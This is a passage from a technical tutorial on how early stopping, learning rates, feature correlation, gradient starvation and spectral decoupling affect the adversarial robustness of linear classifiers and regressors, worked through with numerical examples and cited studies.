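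Suggala and colleagues' objection to the usual definition also applies here. The converged model has learned exactly how the label depends on the input, but it gets the worst score in the table because the formula keeps the label of the original input. If the label is instead updated to match the perturbed input, the same L2 attack leaves the converged model with an error of 0 and the model stopped at time 5 with an error of 7.4, which reverses the ranking. Early stopping therefore makes a model more robust only to changes that should not affect the label.

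### The link to ridge regression

The proof of the factor 1.6862 uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty of strength α on the squared L2 norm of the weights to the squared loss. The ridge solution keeps the fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + α) of each true weight, while gradient flow keeps 1 − exp(−λᵢτ) after training for time τ. Both fractions are small for low-variance directions and close to 1 for high-variance ones. They are similar when α = 1/τ, so training for longer corresponds to a weaker penalty.

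Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) made this comparison for clean data in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*. They proved that, for any set of inputs and any stopping time τ, the expected squared distance between gradient flow's weights and the true weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with α = 1/τ. If both methods are tuned optimally and the true weights have no preferred direction, the ratio is between 1 and 1.22.

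Scetbon and Dohmatob carry the argument over to attacks in three steps:

- The fraction gradient flow has still to learn, exp(−λτ), is never larger than the ridge value 1/(1 + λτ). Its clean error is therefore no higher.
- The fraction it has learned is at most 1.2985 times the ridge fraction, so its weights are at most 1.2985 times as long. Under an L2 attack it does no worse than the ridge model would under an attack 1.2985 times as large.
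- Enlarging an attack by that factor raises the attacked error by at most 1.2985² = 1.6862.

Xing, Zhang and Cheng proved that the best linear model under an L2 attack with strength between the two thresholds is a ridge solution. In the running example, that solution has α = 0.16, which corresponds to an effective time of 6.2, close to the best stopping time of 7.

Ali and colleagues also show that each point on the path exactly solves a penalised problem whose penalty differs between directions. In the running example at time 5, the penalty is 0.007 on the wide coordinate and 0.195 on the narrow one, whereas ridge regression with α = 1/5 would put 0.2 on both. Early stopping therefore mainly penalises the narrow coordinate, which is the one an L2 attacker would use.

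An explicit penalty can do the same job as early stopping. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) reports that stopping early doesn't improve clean error once the ridge penalty is well chosen. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, shows that training least squares on L2-attacked inputs also leads to a ridge solution whenever the training converges.

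### Noisy labels

So far the data have been unlimited and free of noise, and the narrow coordinate carried real information. With a finite sample and noisy labels, low-variance directions become fragile for another reason. Ali and colleagues give the variance that label noise adds to a weight. For noise variance σ², N training examples and a direction with variance λ, it is

σ²/N × (1 − exp(−λτ))² / λ

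The division by λ makes noise most harmful in the directions that vary least. Suppose a training sample has 10,000 examples, noise variance 1, and 1,000 irrelevant directions with variance 0.01 each. At convergence, each of their weights has variance 1/(10,000 × 0.01) = 0.01, so together the weights have an L2 norm of about √10 = 3.2. They add 0.1 to the clean error. If the rest of the model is exact and contributes nothing to the norm, the attack of size 0.2 raises the error from 0.1 to 0.82. Stopping at time 5 reduces both errors by a factor of 420.

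Early stopping works here, and the objection about labels does not apply because the irrelevant directions have no bearing on the right answer. *Gradient-Flow Optimization as Dynamic Random-Effects Inference* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop, based on the training loss that remains in each direction. High-variance directions hold much of the loss early in training, but nearly all of it is in low-variance directions late in training, when further steps mainly fit noise. The rule stops training when the remaining loss in each direction is uncorrelated with that direction's variance. It was designed for prediction on clean inputs, but the best time to stop for robustness may be earlier.

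In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training and repeating the experiment over 100 random splits. The attacker could change each input by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The median attacked error was lowest after 20 passes over the data, and the median clean error was lowest after 30. Between pass 30 and pass 1,000, the clean error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681, while the attacked error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042.

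Peng and Yang also prove that in nonlinear regression, any method that fits noisy labels exactly or almost exactly has a worse attacked error than the best possible method, however it was trained. An exact fit has to pass through every noisy label, so an attacker can raise the error by moving a test input towards the nearest training point with a bad label. More data can make this worse by putting more such points within the attacker's reach. In one simulation, going from 80 to 300 training examples lowered the attacked error of a smoothing method from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised that of an exact-fitting method from 1.233 to 2.246. A linear model can't bend around single points, so the mechanism differs from the one in the running example, but in both cases clean error is a poor guide to when to stop training.

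### What the learning rate changes

For small η, the learning rate only rescales time. Fifty steps at η = 0.1 and 500 steps at η = 0.01 both reach effective time 5 and give almost the same weights. With η = 0.1, the wide weight is 0.9948, compared with 0.9933 for gradient flow.

A direction with variance λ converges only if |1 − ηλ| is below 1, which requires a learning rate η below 2/λ. Because all directions share the same learning rate, the largest variance sets the limit for all of them, 2/λmax. In the running example the limit is 2. Adding a third coordinate with variance 100, unrelated to the label, would lower it to 0.02. With a learning rate just below that, the narrow coordinate's weight would reach only 0.10 after fifty steps. A high-variance direction can therefore delay the learning of fragile directions even if it carries no information about the label.

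Between 1/λmax and 2/λmax the factor 1 − ηλmax is negative, so the weight in the widest direction jumps back and forth across its target. The jumps shrink slowly near the limit, which gives narrow directions time to catch up. After 50 steps in the running example:

| Learning rate | Wide weight | Narrow weight | Clean error | Attacked error (L2, ε = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.29 |
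| 1 | 1.00 | 3.95 | 0.37 | 1.82 |
| 1.98 | 0.64 | 6.32 | 0.27 | 2.93 |
| 1.99 | 0.39 | 6.34 | 0.50 | 3.55 |

Most of the increase in the narrow weight is due to the longer effective time, 99 instead of 5, but the oscillation also has an effect. At η = 1.98, the wide weight is 0.64 after 50 steps and about 1.36 after 51, although one step at η = 1 gives exactly the right value.

Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2022), in *On the Benefits of Large Learning Rates for Kernel Methods*, show that the order of learning reverses above η = 2/(λmax + λmin), where the widest direction becomes the slowest to converge. In the running example, this happens for rates between 1.9802 and the limit of 2. The range is narrow whenever the variances differ greatly, because its width is about λmin/λmax times the limit.

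*Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems* (Nakkiran, 2020) gave the first small example in which a large initial learning rate improves performance on clean data. Each input is one of two unit vectors, with equal probability, and there are three training examples. With probability 3/4, one vector appears twice and the other once. In that case, the training loss gives the two coordinates weights of 2/3 and 1/3, while the true loss gives both ½. Suppose training stops at a fixed training loss L. A very small learning rate throughout leaves most of the error in the rarer coordinate, and the true loss is about 1.5L. A large learning rate followed by a small one leaves the error in the more common coordinate, and the true loss is about 0.75L.

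Beugnot and colleagues extend this to kernel methods, which are linear models on a large set of computed features. They tested it on 1,000 handwritten digits. Among models stopped at the same training loss, those trained with learning rates close to the limit had higher test accuracy, but the advantage disappeared when they trained the models to a lower loss.

A large learning rate helps in these cases because the weights end up closer to the true ones, but in the running example that makes the model more fragile. At η = 1.99, 50 steps bring the clean error to 0.50, which gradient flow reaches at effective time 35. At that clean error, the distance to the true weights is 3.7 for the large rate and 7.1 for gradient flow, but the large rate's attacked error is more than twice as high (3.55 compared with 1.58).

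### Large steps on single examples

Each training step usually uses one example or a small batch, which is called stochastic gradient descent. The stability limit then depends on individual examples, so a learning rate that is stable for the full data set can be too large for some of them.

*Direction Matters* (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) shows the effect with two perpendicular training inputs, (2, 0) and (0, 1), a target of zero for both, and starting weights of 0.6. The loss omits the factor ½. At η = 0.275, a full-data step multiplies the first weight by −0.1 and the second by 0.725. Training on one example at a time multiplies them by −1.2 and 0.45 per pass, so the first weight grows while the second shrinks. After ten passes they are 3.7 and 0.0002, so the stochastic method has learned the low-variance direction first. The learning rate then drops to 0.025, and 20 more passes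 bring the weights to 0.04 and 0.00007. Full-data training on the same schedule leaves an error of 0.014, all of it in the second weight.

With a small learning rate, stochastic gradient descent behaves like full-batch gradient descent and learns high-variance directions first. *Complex Stochastic Gradient Descent and Directional Bias in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2026) extends this result to complex-valued kernel regression.

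The general theorem of Wu and colleagues is about which examples the model fits first. Its inputs vary equally in all directions, and the high-variance directions of the training set are those of its longest examples. Since no feature in this setting varies less than others across the whole population, the theorem does not show that ordinary stochastic training prefers fragile features.

*The Fourth Quadrant* is more relevant to robustness. It considers one informative coordinate with variance γ and d nuisance coordinates with variance 1, and allows only one pass over the data. Each example is used only once, so the learning-rate limit for repeated examples does not apply. With γ = 100, d = 2,000 and a single training example, repeated steps on that example would be stable only for η below 2/2,100 = 0.00095. But the single step with the lowest test error uses η = 100/12,000 = 0.0083, nearly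 nine times as large. It gives a test error of 0.17, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The squared error on the training example is 272, because the prediction overshoots the label by 16.5.

The same step leaves weights with an L2 norm of 0.37 on the nuisance coordinates. In a random test input, these coordinates have a length of about 45 (√2,000) and typically shift the prediction by 0.37. An attacker can cause the same shift with a perturbation of length 1. Training can therefore reach good test error well before robustness, which in this model requires more training examples.

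### Attacks for which no stopping time works

The guarantee for early stopping relies on the fact that an L2 attacker does the most damage in the directions that gradient descent learns last. This is not true of other attacks. Scetbon and Dohmatob give an example with two coordinates, each with variance 1, and true weights 1/√m and 1. The attacker's changes must stay within an ellipse that allows up to ε√m in the first coordinate but only ε/√m in the second.

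Let m = 100 and ε = 0.5. The first coordinate then has a true weight of 0.1, and the attacker can move it by 5. The second has a true weight of 1, and the attacker can move it by 0.05. A robust model would ignore the first coordinate. For example, the weights (0, 1) have a clean error of 0.01 and an attacked error of 0.020. Because the variances are equal, gradient descent learns both weights at the same speed, so every point on its path is a multiple of (0.1, 1). The lowest attacked error on that path is 0.25, twelve times that of (0, 1). The ratio is about 1,200 at m = 10,000 and grows without limit as m increases.

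Scetbon and Dohmatob prove a similar failure for L∞ attacks in many dimensions, even when ε shrinks towards zero. To see how it happens, suppose, with numbers like those in the previous section, that all coordinates are independent with variance 1, one has a true weight of 1, and 10,000 have a true weight of 0.003. The weak coordinates account for only 0.09 of the label's total variance of 1.09, but 30 of the 31 units of L1 norm. With ε = 0.06, the converged model has an attacked error of 3.46. The best stopping time is zero, before any training, which gives an error of 1.09. Keeping only the strong coordinate would reduce the attacked error to 0.12. They avoid this failure by giving features different learning rates, which changes the path that gradient descent takes.

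### When longer training restores robustness

In the Tsipras model with p = 1, the strong feature x₁ always equals the label, but one gradient step gives a classifier that fails under an L∞ attack of size 0.06. Under squared loss, the closed form describes how the classifier changes with further training.

The 10,000 weak features act through the pooled direction, their sum divided by 100. It has variance 10, x₁ has variance 1, and the average product of the two is 3. The variances along the principal directions are the roots of λ² − 11λ + 1 = 0, which are 10.9 and 0.092. The least-squares solution puts a weight of 1 on x₁ and 0 on everything else. Starting from zero, the weights at effective time τ are

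x₁: 1 − 0.916 e^(−0.092τ) − 0.084 e^(−10.9τ)
pooled: 0.277 (e^(−0.092τ) − e^(−10.9τ))

The pooled weight rises quickly and then decays slowly to zero. Its peak comes at ln(10.9/0.092)/(10.9 − 0.092) = 0.44.

| Effective time | Weight on x₁ | Pooled weight | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy (L∞, ε = 0.06) | Average L2 distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 99.97% | 0.5% | 3.1 |
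| 5 | 0.42 | 0.18 | over 99.99% | 23% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.11 | over 99.99% | 99% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.04 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 1.2 |

Here the fragility to L∞ attacks fades with further training, so stopping early preserves it. Gradient descent still learns the high-variance direction first, and that direction is still more robust to L2 attacks, as the last column shows. But it is fragile to L∞ attacks because it consists mostly of weak features, which an L∞ attacker can shift all at once.

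*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the same formula for the peak in a linear model with correlated features and uses it as a stopping time. In that model, the weights that rise and then fall belong to the core features, which the model should use, so stopping at the peak reduces its reliance on an unwanted feature. The benefit is negligible when the correlation is small and grows as the correlation increases. In the Tsipras model, the weight that rises and then falls belongs to the fragile features, so stopping at the peak is close to the worst choice against L∞ attacks.

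Clean accuracy is almost no help in detecting this. It reaches 99.96% after the first step, but reaching effective time 10 takes at least 55 steps because the learning rate must stay below the stability limit of 2/10.9 = 0.18. Someone who stopped training when clean accuracy levelled off would therefore keep the fragile classifier.

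## How correlation between features decides which is learned

So far, the weak features have had independent noise, which is why averaging 10,000 of them works so well. In real features, the noise is often correlated. For example, brightening a photograph shifts all its pixels together. Even a noise correlation of 0.01 changes which feature gradient descent relies on at the end of training.

### A ceiling on pooling

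The model of Tsipras and colleagues, again with p = 0.7, μ = 0.03 and 10,000 weak features, can be changed so that the noise in any two weak features has correlation r. One way is to make each feature's noise the sum of a part shared by all the weak features, with variance r, and an independent part, with variance 1 − r. Averaging the features cancels the independent parts but not the shared one.

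The sum of d weak features has mean dμy. Its noise variance is d from the individual features plus d(d − 1)r from the pairs. Dividing the size of the mean by the standard deviation gives

pooled signal-to-noise ratio = μ√d / √(1 + (d − 1)r)

and the sign of the sum matches the label with probability Φ(ratio). With r = 0 the ratio grows without limit, and it is 3 for 10,000 features (99.9% accuracy). With any positive r it levels off at μ/√r, which is the ratio for 1/r independent features. For r = 0.01, the ceiling is 0.3, or 61.8% accuracy. With 100 features the accuracy is 58.4%, with 1,000 it is 61.3%, and with 10,000 it is 61.7%. All 10,000 together are therefore worth about 99 independent features and are less accurate than the strong feature x₁, which is right 70% of the time. The two are equally accurate at r = 0.0032.

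Such a small correlation would be hard to notice in any single pair of features, but there are about 50 million pairs. Negative correlation instead makes pooling more accurate, but if all pairs have the same correlation r, it can't go below −1/(d − 1).

When noise is correlated across features, combining more of them reduces clean error less but still increases vulnerability to attack. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, study a regression problem where each of m features carries a signal of y/√m, so each feature's signal weakens as m grows. With independent noise of variance 1/m, equal weights of 1/√m give a clean squared error of 1/m. But the L1 norm of the weights is √m, so the error under an L∞ attack grows in proportion to m. With a noise correlation of 0.01, going from 1,000 to 10,000 features lowers the clean error of these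 weights only from 0.0110 to 0.0101, while the L1 norm still rises from 32 to 100.

### From 10,001 weights to two

Training also sets how much weight the pool gets, so the model's accuracy depends on more than this ratio. With unlimited data the weak features are interchangeable, so their weights stay equal if they start at zero. Training can then be described by two weights, w₁ on x₁ and w_p on the pooled direction z, which is the sum of the weak features divided by √d = 100.

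Write v for the noise variance of z, which is 1 + (d − 1)r. Given the label, z has mean 3y, so the average of z² is 9 + v. The average of yx₁ is 0.4, the average of yz is 3, and the average of x₁z is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Under squared loss, gradient flow then follows

rate of change of w₁ = 0.4 − w₁ − 1.2w_p
rate of change of w_p = 3 − 1.2w₁ − (9 + v)w_p

Training ends when both rates are zero, which gives

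w₁ = 0.4v / (v + 7.56)
w_p = 2.52 / (v + 7.56)

More shared noise raises v, which moves weight from the pool to x₁. The table gives the result at convergence for an L∞ attack with ε = 0.06:

| Noise correlation r | Accuracy of weak features alone | w₁ | w_p | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.29 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| 0.0001 | 98.3% | 0.08 | 0.26 | 98.5% | 2.2% |
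| 0.001 | 81.7% | 0.24 | 0.14 | 84.1% | 26.0% |
| 0.01 | 61.7% | 0.37 | 0.02 | 70.9% | 62.7% |
| 0.1 | 53.8% | 0.40 | 0.002 | 70.0% | 70.0% |

The row for r = 0.01 follows from v = 100.99, w₁ = 0.3721 and w_p = 0.0232. The pool adds 3 × 0.0232 = 0.070 to the average score for the true label, so that score is 0.442 when x₁ is right and −0.302 when x₁ is wrong. The standard deviation is 0.0232 × √100.99 = 0.233. Clean accuracy is therefore 0.7 × Φ(1.89) + 0.3 × Φ(−1.30) = 70.9%. The weights have an L1 norm of 0.372 + 100 × 0.0232 = 2.69, so the attack lowers each score by 0.162, and attacked accuracy is 0.7 × Φ(1.20) + 0.3 × Φ(−1.99) = 62.7%.

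Taken individually, each weak feature is equally useful in every row, and the same attack reverses it. Listing the usefulness and robustness of each feature would therefore not explain why one model fails almost completely under attack while another loses eight points.

The weak features still make the r = 0.01 model less accurate under attack. Compared with using x₁ alone, which scores 70% with or without the attack, the model gains 0.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 7.3 points of attacked accuracy. Logistic loss gives similar results, with 71% clean accuracy and 61% attacked accuracy.

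### The path to the robust solution

The final weights for r = 0.01 favour x₁, but gradient descent doesn't move the weights straight towards their final values. The shared noise makes the pooled direction a poor predictor but also raises its variance from 10 to 110. Variance sets the speed of learning, as in the closed-form solution for squared loss, so gradient descent learns the pooled direction about 110 times as fast as x₁.

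The two principal directions have variances 110.0 and 0.987, and starting from zero the weights at effective time τ are

w₁ = 0.3721 − 0.3718e^(−0.987τ) − 0.0003e^(−110τ)
w_p = 0.0232 + 0.0041e^(−0.987τ) − 0.0273e^(−110τ)

| Effective time | w₁ | w_p | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy (L∞, ε = 0.06) | Attacked accuracy (L2, ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.026 | 62% | 39% | 58% |
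| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.026 | 68% | 47% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.025 | 70% | 53% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.023 | 71% | 62% | 43% |
| no limit | 0.37 | 0.023 | 71% | 63% | 43% |

At time 0.03 the pooled weight has slightly overshot its final value, but w₁ has barely moved. Stopping there lowers clean accuracy by 9 points and accuracy under the L∞ attack by 24 points. The stability limit on the learning rate is 2/110 = 0.018, so reaching time 3 takes at least 165 steps.

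Stopping early has the opposite effect in the last column, where it raises accuracy under an L2 attack of size 1 from 43% to 58%. This agrees with the earlier result that early stopping can protect against L2 attacks. Gradient descent learns the pool first because the pool has high variance, which also makes the pool hard for an L2 attacker to move. An L2 attack of size 1 can move x₁ from 1 to 0, but it shifts z, whose standard deviation is about 10, by at most 1. The L∞ attack moves z by 6, so early stopping makes that attack more effective by favouring the pool.

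The size of the L2 attack also matters. At ε = 0.5, the model at time 0.03 scores 60% and the converged model scores 61%.

### Sums before differences

Correlation can also give weight to a feature that is unrelated to the label. Suppose that x₁ = 0.1y + n and x₂ = n, where n is the same noise of variance 1 in both. On its own, x₁ predicts the label correctly 54% of the time, and x₂ does no better than chance. But x₁ − x₂ = 0.1y, so the weights (10, −10) predict the label perfectly.

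The sum of two positively correlated features varies much more than their difference. Here the principal variances are 2.005 and 0.005, so gradient descent learns the difference slowly. Accuracy is 60% at effective time 2 and 98% at time 20, but the weights only get halfway to their final values at about time 139.

The converged model is fragile because its weights have an L1 norm of 20. An L∞ attack of 0.06 lowers a score of 1 by 1.2, which reduces accuracy from 100% to zero. An L2 attack needs a length of only 0.071 to do the same. Gradient descent learns the fragile direction last in this example, where it is a difference of features, but learned it first in the pooled example, where it was a sum.

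### Perfectly redundant features

In the limiting case, several coordinates carry the same signal with no noise. Suppose one coordinate equals *ay* and *k* others each equal *by*, where *y* is the label. Any of them alone classifies perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer one over another.

Every example then has the same input apart from its sign, and every gradient step from zero changes the weights in proportion to (a, b, …, b). The ratio between the weights never changes. Under squared loss, the weights end at a/(a² + kb²) on the large coordinate and b/(a² + kb²) on each small one. A coordinate contributes its weight times its value to the score, so

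share of the large coordinate = a² / (a² + kb²)
share of the k copies together = kb² / (a² + kb²)

Gradient descent gives each coordinate a share of the prediction proportional to its squared scale, so k copies of scale b together contribute more than the large coordinate of scale a when kb² exceeds a². The scale is squared because a coordinate's contribution is its weight times its value, and a coordinate with a tenth of the value also gets a tenth of the weight. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, it takes more than 100 copies to contribute more than the large coordinate.

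With 200 copies, the large coordinate supplies a third of the score and the copies supply two thirds. The weights are 0.333 on the large coordinate and 0.0333 on each copy. Their L1 norm is 7, so an L∞ attacker needs ε = 1/7 = 0.143 to reduce the score from 1 to 0. A model that used the large coordinate alone would have the same perfect clean accuracy and withstand any ε below 1. This example supports the claim that gradient descent can converge to a fragile model even when an equally accurate robust one exists.

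Adding the 200 copies makes the model less robust to L∞ attacks but more robust to L2 attacks. The weights have an L2 norm of 0.577, so an attacker has to move an input by 1.73, compared with 1 when the model uses only the large coordinate. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) describes a similar effect in regression models that fit the data with the smallest possible L2 norm, where adding features can increase or decrease robustness. Its examples of harm include L∞ attacks.

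Noise in the copies makes gradient descent shift weight from them to x₁. In the Tsipras model with p = 1, x₁ is perfect and the pooled direction carries noise of variance v. With 10,000 copies of scale 0.03, the rule predicts that the weights start split 9 to 1 in favour of the pool, since 10,000 × 0.03² = 9. Gradient descent then shifts weight to x₁ at a speed of roughly v/(10 + v), so the split is permanent if there is no noise. The speed is 0.09 for independent noise and 0.9 for noise with correlation r = 0.01, so correlated noise makes the shift about ten times faster.

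### Gradient starvation

With logistic loss, one feature can also slow the learning of another. The update divides each example's contribution by 1 + exp(y w·x), and this divisor is the same for every feature of the example. It is 2 when y w·x is 0 and about 149 when y w·x is 5. Once one feature has raised y w·x to 5, the example therefore changes the weights of the other features about 75 times more slowly than at the start.

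*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) named this effect gradient starvation. In the paper's set-up, every example of one class contains feature A, only some also contain feature B, and neither feature occurs in the other class. Any example with feature B therefore belongs to the first class, but B is rarer than A.

A linear version is easy to follow. Let both features equal 1 when present, and let B occur in a tenth of the class. With weights A and B starting at zero, the learning speeds, averaged over that class, are

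speed of A = 0.9/(1 + e^A) + 0.1/(1 + e^(A+B))
speed of B = 0.1/(1 + e^(A+B))

When the model is 99.99% confident on inputs that contain only A, the weight on A is 9.21 and the weight on B is about 0.67, so the model is only 66% confident on inputs that contain only B. If A had been missing from the data, the model would have reached 99.9% confidence on B in the same training time. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, in the same situation, their one-hidden-layer network is at most 72% confident on inputs that contain only B.

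Longer training would fix this only in principle. The weight on B never stops growing, but it grows roughly as the logarithm of the weight on A, which grows as the logarithm of training time. Reaching 99.9% confidence on B requires a weight of about 9,000 on A and a training time on the order of e^9,000.

The effect depends on the examples being easy to fit. In the model with r = 0.01, x₁ is wrong on 30% of examples and the pool on 38%, so many examples keep large gradients and both features reach their proper weights.

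To test the idea on photographs, Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every picture of a dog, darkened every picture of a cat, and trained a standard deep network to tell them apart. The network correctly classified 100% of test pictures altered in the same way, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones. They conclude that brightness starved all the other features. The result is consistent with that, but it could also occur if the network had learned some of the shapes and given brightness much more weight.

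### A formal version and a proposed remedy

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) proves that strengthening one feature can lower a trained model's response to another, in which case the first feature is said to starve the second. The paper treats a very wide network as a linear model. Its features are the singular vectors of the training data, multiplied by the labels, and a feature's strength is its singular value. The proof applies to logistic loss with a small penalty on the weights, when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly in the examples.

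Their smallest example has two training points. With both labels set to +1, the inputs are (0.8s, −1.2) and (0.6s, 1.6), where s is the strength of feature 1 and feature 2 has a fixed strength of 2. The response to feature 2 is 0.8 times the second point's score minus 0.6 times the first's. Take the sum of the two logistic losses and add 0.005 times the squared length of the weights:

| Strength of feature 1 | Score of first point | Score of second point | Response to feature 2 |
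|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.48 | 4.48 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 6.84 | 5.90 | 0.62 |

Feature 2 is the same in both rows, but the model's response to it falls by almost a third. The theorem describes where training ends, so it doesn't directly show gradients shrinking along the way.

The proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises the squared scores instead of the squared weights. With the same coefficient, both points then get a score of 3.36 and the response to feature 2 is 0.67 for any value of s. The penalty limits how confident the model becomes on examples it already classifies correctly.

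Pezeshki and colleagues trained a small network on two interlocking crescents of points. When a straight line could barely separate the classes, the network learned an almost straight boundary very close to the points and did not use the vertical coordinate. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser made no difference, but spectral decoupling produced a curved boundary that was farther from the points on both sides.

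"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" also reports attacks on convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. With perturbations of size 0.05, accuracy was 30.1% after ordinary training and 67.7% with spectral decoupling, while clean accuracy hardly changed (92.8% and 92.9%). This is the paper's most direct evidence that starvation contributes to fragility. The true gain may be smaller, because the penalty strength was chosen partly for accuracy under attack, and the paper used one gradient-based attack. Spectral decoupling penalizes the network's scores, which changes the gradients that such an attack follows.

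Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4% on handwritten digits whose colours matched the label in training and usually contradicted it in testing. The network still used colour. On blank coloured images, it followed the colour and scored 9.4%, as did the network trained without spectral decoupling, but it was much less confident. A digit's shape could therefore outweigh the colour when a digit was present. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the method on the test set for this experiment, and they say the result should be read only as showing that it is possible to control which features a network learns.

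### Tests and criticism

The main challenge to the theory comes from a linear model in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Each input has 300 coordinates. One always equals the label, another is a shortcut ten times as large that agrees with the label 90% of the time in training, and the other 298 are noise. The model trains on 1,000 examples with logistic loss and is then tested on data where the shortcut is wrong 90% of the time. Training accuracy is 100%, but test accuracy stays below 40%, even though the first coordinate still equals the label in the test data.

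Their explanation is about where training ends. When a linear model can fit all the examples, gradient descent on logistic loss approaches the direction of the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1. A weight of about 0.1 on the shortcut is enough for the examples it gets right, and the model can fit the rest by memorising their noise. With 10 exceptions among 1,000 examples and 10,000 noise coordinates, this solution has a squared weight length of about 0.02, compared with 1 for the perfect coordinate alone.

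The starvation theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that different examples are nearly perpendicular, and the examples here share a large shortcut coordinate. Spectral decoupling still brings test accuracy to 100%. Puli and colleagues argue that it works by pushing all examples towards the same score. A model that relies on the shortcut gives higher scores to the examples that the shortcut classifies correctly, whereas the perfect coordinate can give every example the same score. They prove that with fewer weights than examples, only the perfect coordinate can do this. The starvation and equal-score accounts both fit the two-point example, where decoupling the features is the same as equalising the scores, but the equal-score account also covers the case here.

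A shortcut in this sense also differs from a non-robust feature. The shortcut of size 10 fails because its relation to the label changes between data sets, even though it is ten times harder for an attacker to reverse than the perfect coordinate. Evidence that a remedy reduces reliance on shortcuts is therefore only indirect evidence about whether it protects against adversarial attacks.

The measured benefit of spectral decoupling also depends on how well the baseline is tuned. Pezeshki and colleagues tested the method on celebrity photographs, where the task is to recognise blond hair and few training images show blond men. They report that it raised accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both methods and got 72.8% with ordinary training and 81.4% with spectral decoupling, so most of the original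 gap came from a weak baseline. They also found gains of about 10 points on both a bird data set and a collection of online comments, although each figure averages only two training runs.

Results in medical imaging are mixed as well. In *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2021) found that a prostate cancer classifier trained with spectral decoupling was 9.5 points more accurate on slides from another hospital. But when they planted small cut-out squares as a misleading cue, the simple version of the penalty didn't help. A version with four settings, tuned on the test data, raised accuracy from 75.2% to 83.7%. In a study of COVID-19 X-rays, they added training images whose source gave away the diagnosis. Performance on outside data fell by almost the same amount with and without spectral decoupling, so it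 hadn't prevented the shortcut. *Augment like there's no tomorrow* (2022) reports that replacing spectral decoupling with weight decay lowered performance by up to 25 points under two common ways of varying the training images, but by at most 4 points under a stronger one.

There is other evidence that networks leave useful features unused. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits a task in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either half is enough to determine the label. In the original 2020 experiments, no network, whatever its size, used the photograph, even with adversarial training. The 2026 paper reports that networks do use the photograph when researchers select the top-ranked components in a spectral analysis.

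Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found a case where the unused features were better. Their networks classified tissue samples, fabrics and other textures mostly by smooth, large-scale variation. Removing that variation from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, because the networks then learned the fine detail. In Goh's plot of truck and frog pictures, L2 attacks could overturn fine detail most easily. If the same is true of these textures, starvation was making the networks less accurate but harder to attack. This is a guess, because Şirin and colleagues tested blur and fog, not adversarial attacks.

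Spectral decoupling can't change how much the model relies on each feature when the features are perfectly redundant. Penalising the scores changes the factor that multiplies each example's gradient, but that factor is the same for every feature in the example. With one coordinate of scale 1 and 200 copies of scale 0.1, every step still changes the large coordinate's weight 10 times as much as each copy's, and the fragile copies still supply two thirds of the score. Changing that share requires an update that treats the coordinates differently.

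## Separate learning rates for each feature, sign descent and Adam

Changing a feature's units changes how gradient descent divides weight between features. Suppose again that there is one noise-free coordinate of scale 1 and 200 copies of scale 0.1. The large coordinate supplies a third of the score, and an L∞ attacker needs ε = 0.143 to bring the score to zero. If we record the large coordinate in units a tenth the size, its scale becomes 10 and its share rises to 100/102, or 98%. The attacker, still limited in the old units, now needs ε = 0.85. Standardising, which divides every coordinate by its standard deviation, has the opposite effect. All 201 coordinates get the same share, and the attacker needs only ε = 0.10. Clean accuracy is perfect in all three cases.

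### Rescaling is a learning rate

Suppose a model trains on sx instead of x, with weight v. It makes the same predictions as a model with weight w = sv on the original coordinate x. If the gradient for w is g, the gradient for v is sg, so a gradient descent step with learning rate η changes v by −ηsg and w by −ηs²g. Multiplying a coordinate by s therefore multiplies its effective learning rate by s².

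The wide and narrow coordinates from the early-stopping example (variances 1 and 0.01, true weights 1 and 10) show what this does to training. Standardising multiplies the narrow coordinate by 10 and its learning rate by 100, so gradient descent learns both at the same speed. The wide weight follows the same course either way. The table gives the narrow weight in original units, and the squared error under an L2 attack of 0.2, also in original units:

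| Effective time | Narrow weight, raw | Attacked error, raw | Narrow weight, standardised | Attacked error, standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.35 | 6.32 | 2.94 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 1.29 | 9.93 | 4.02 |

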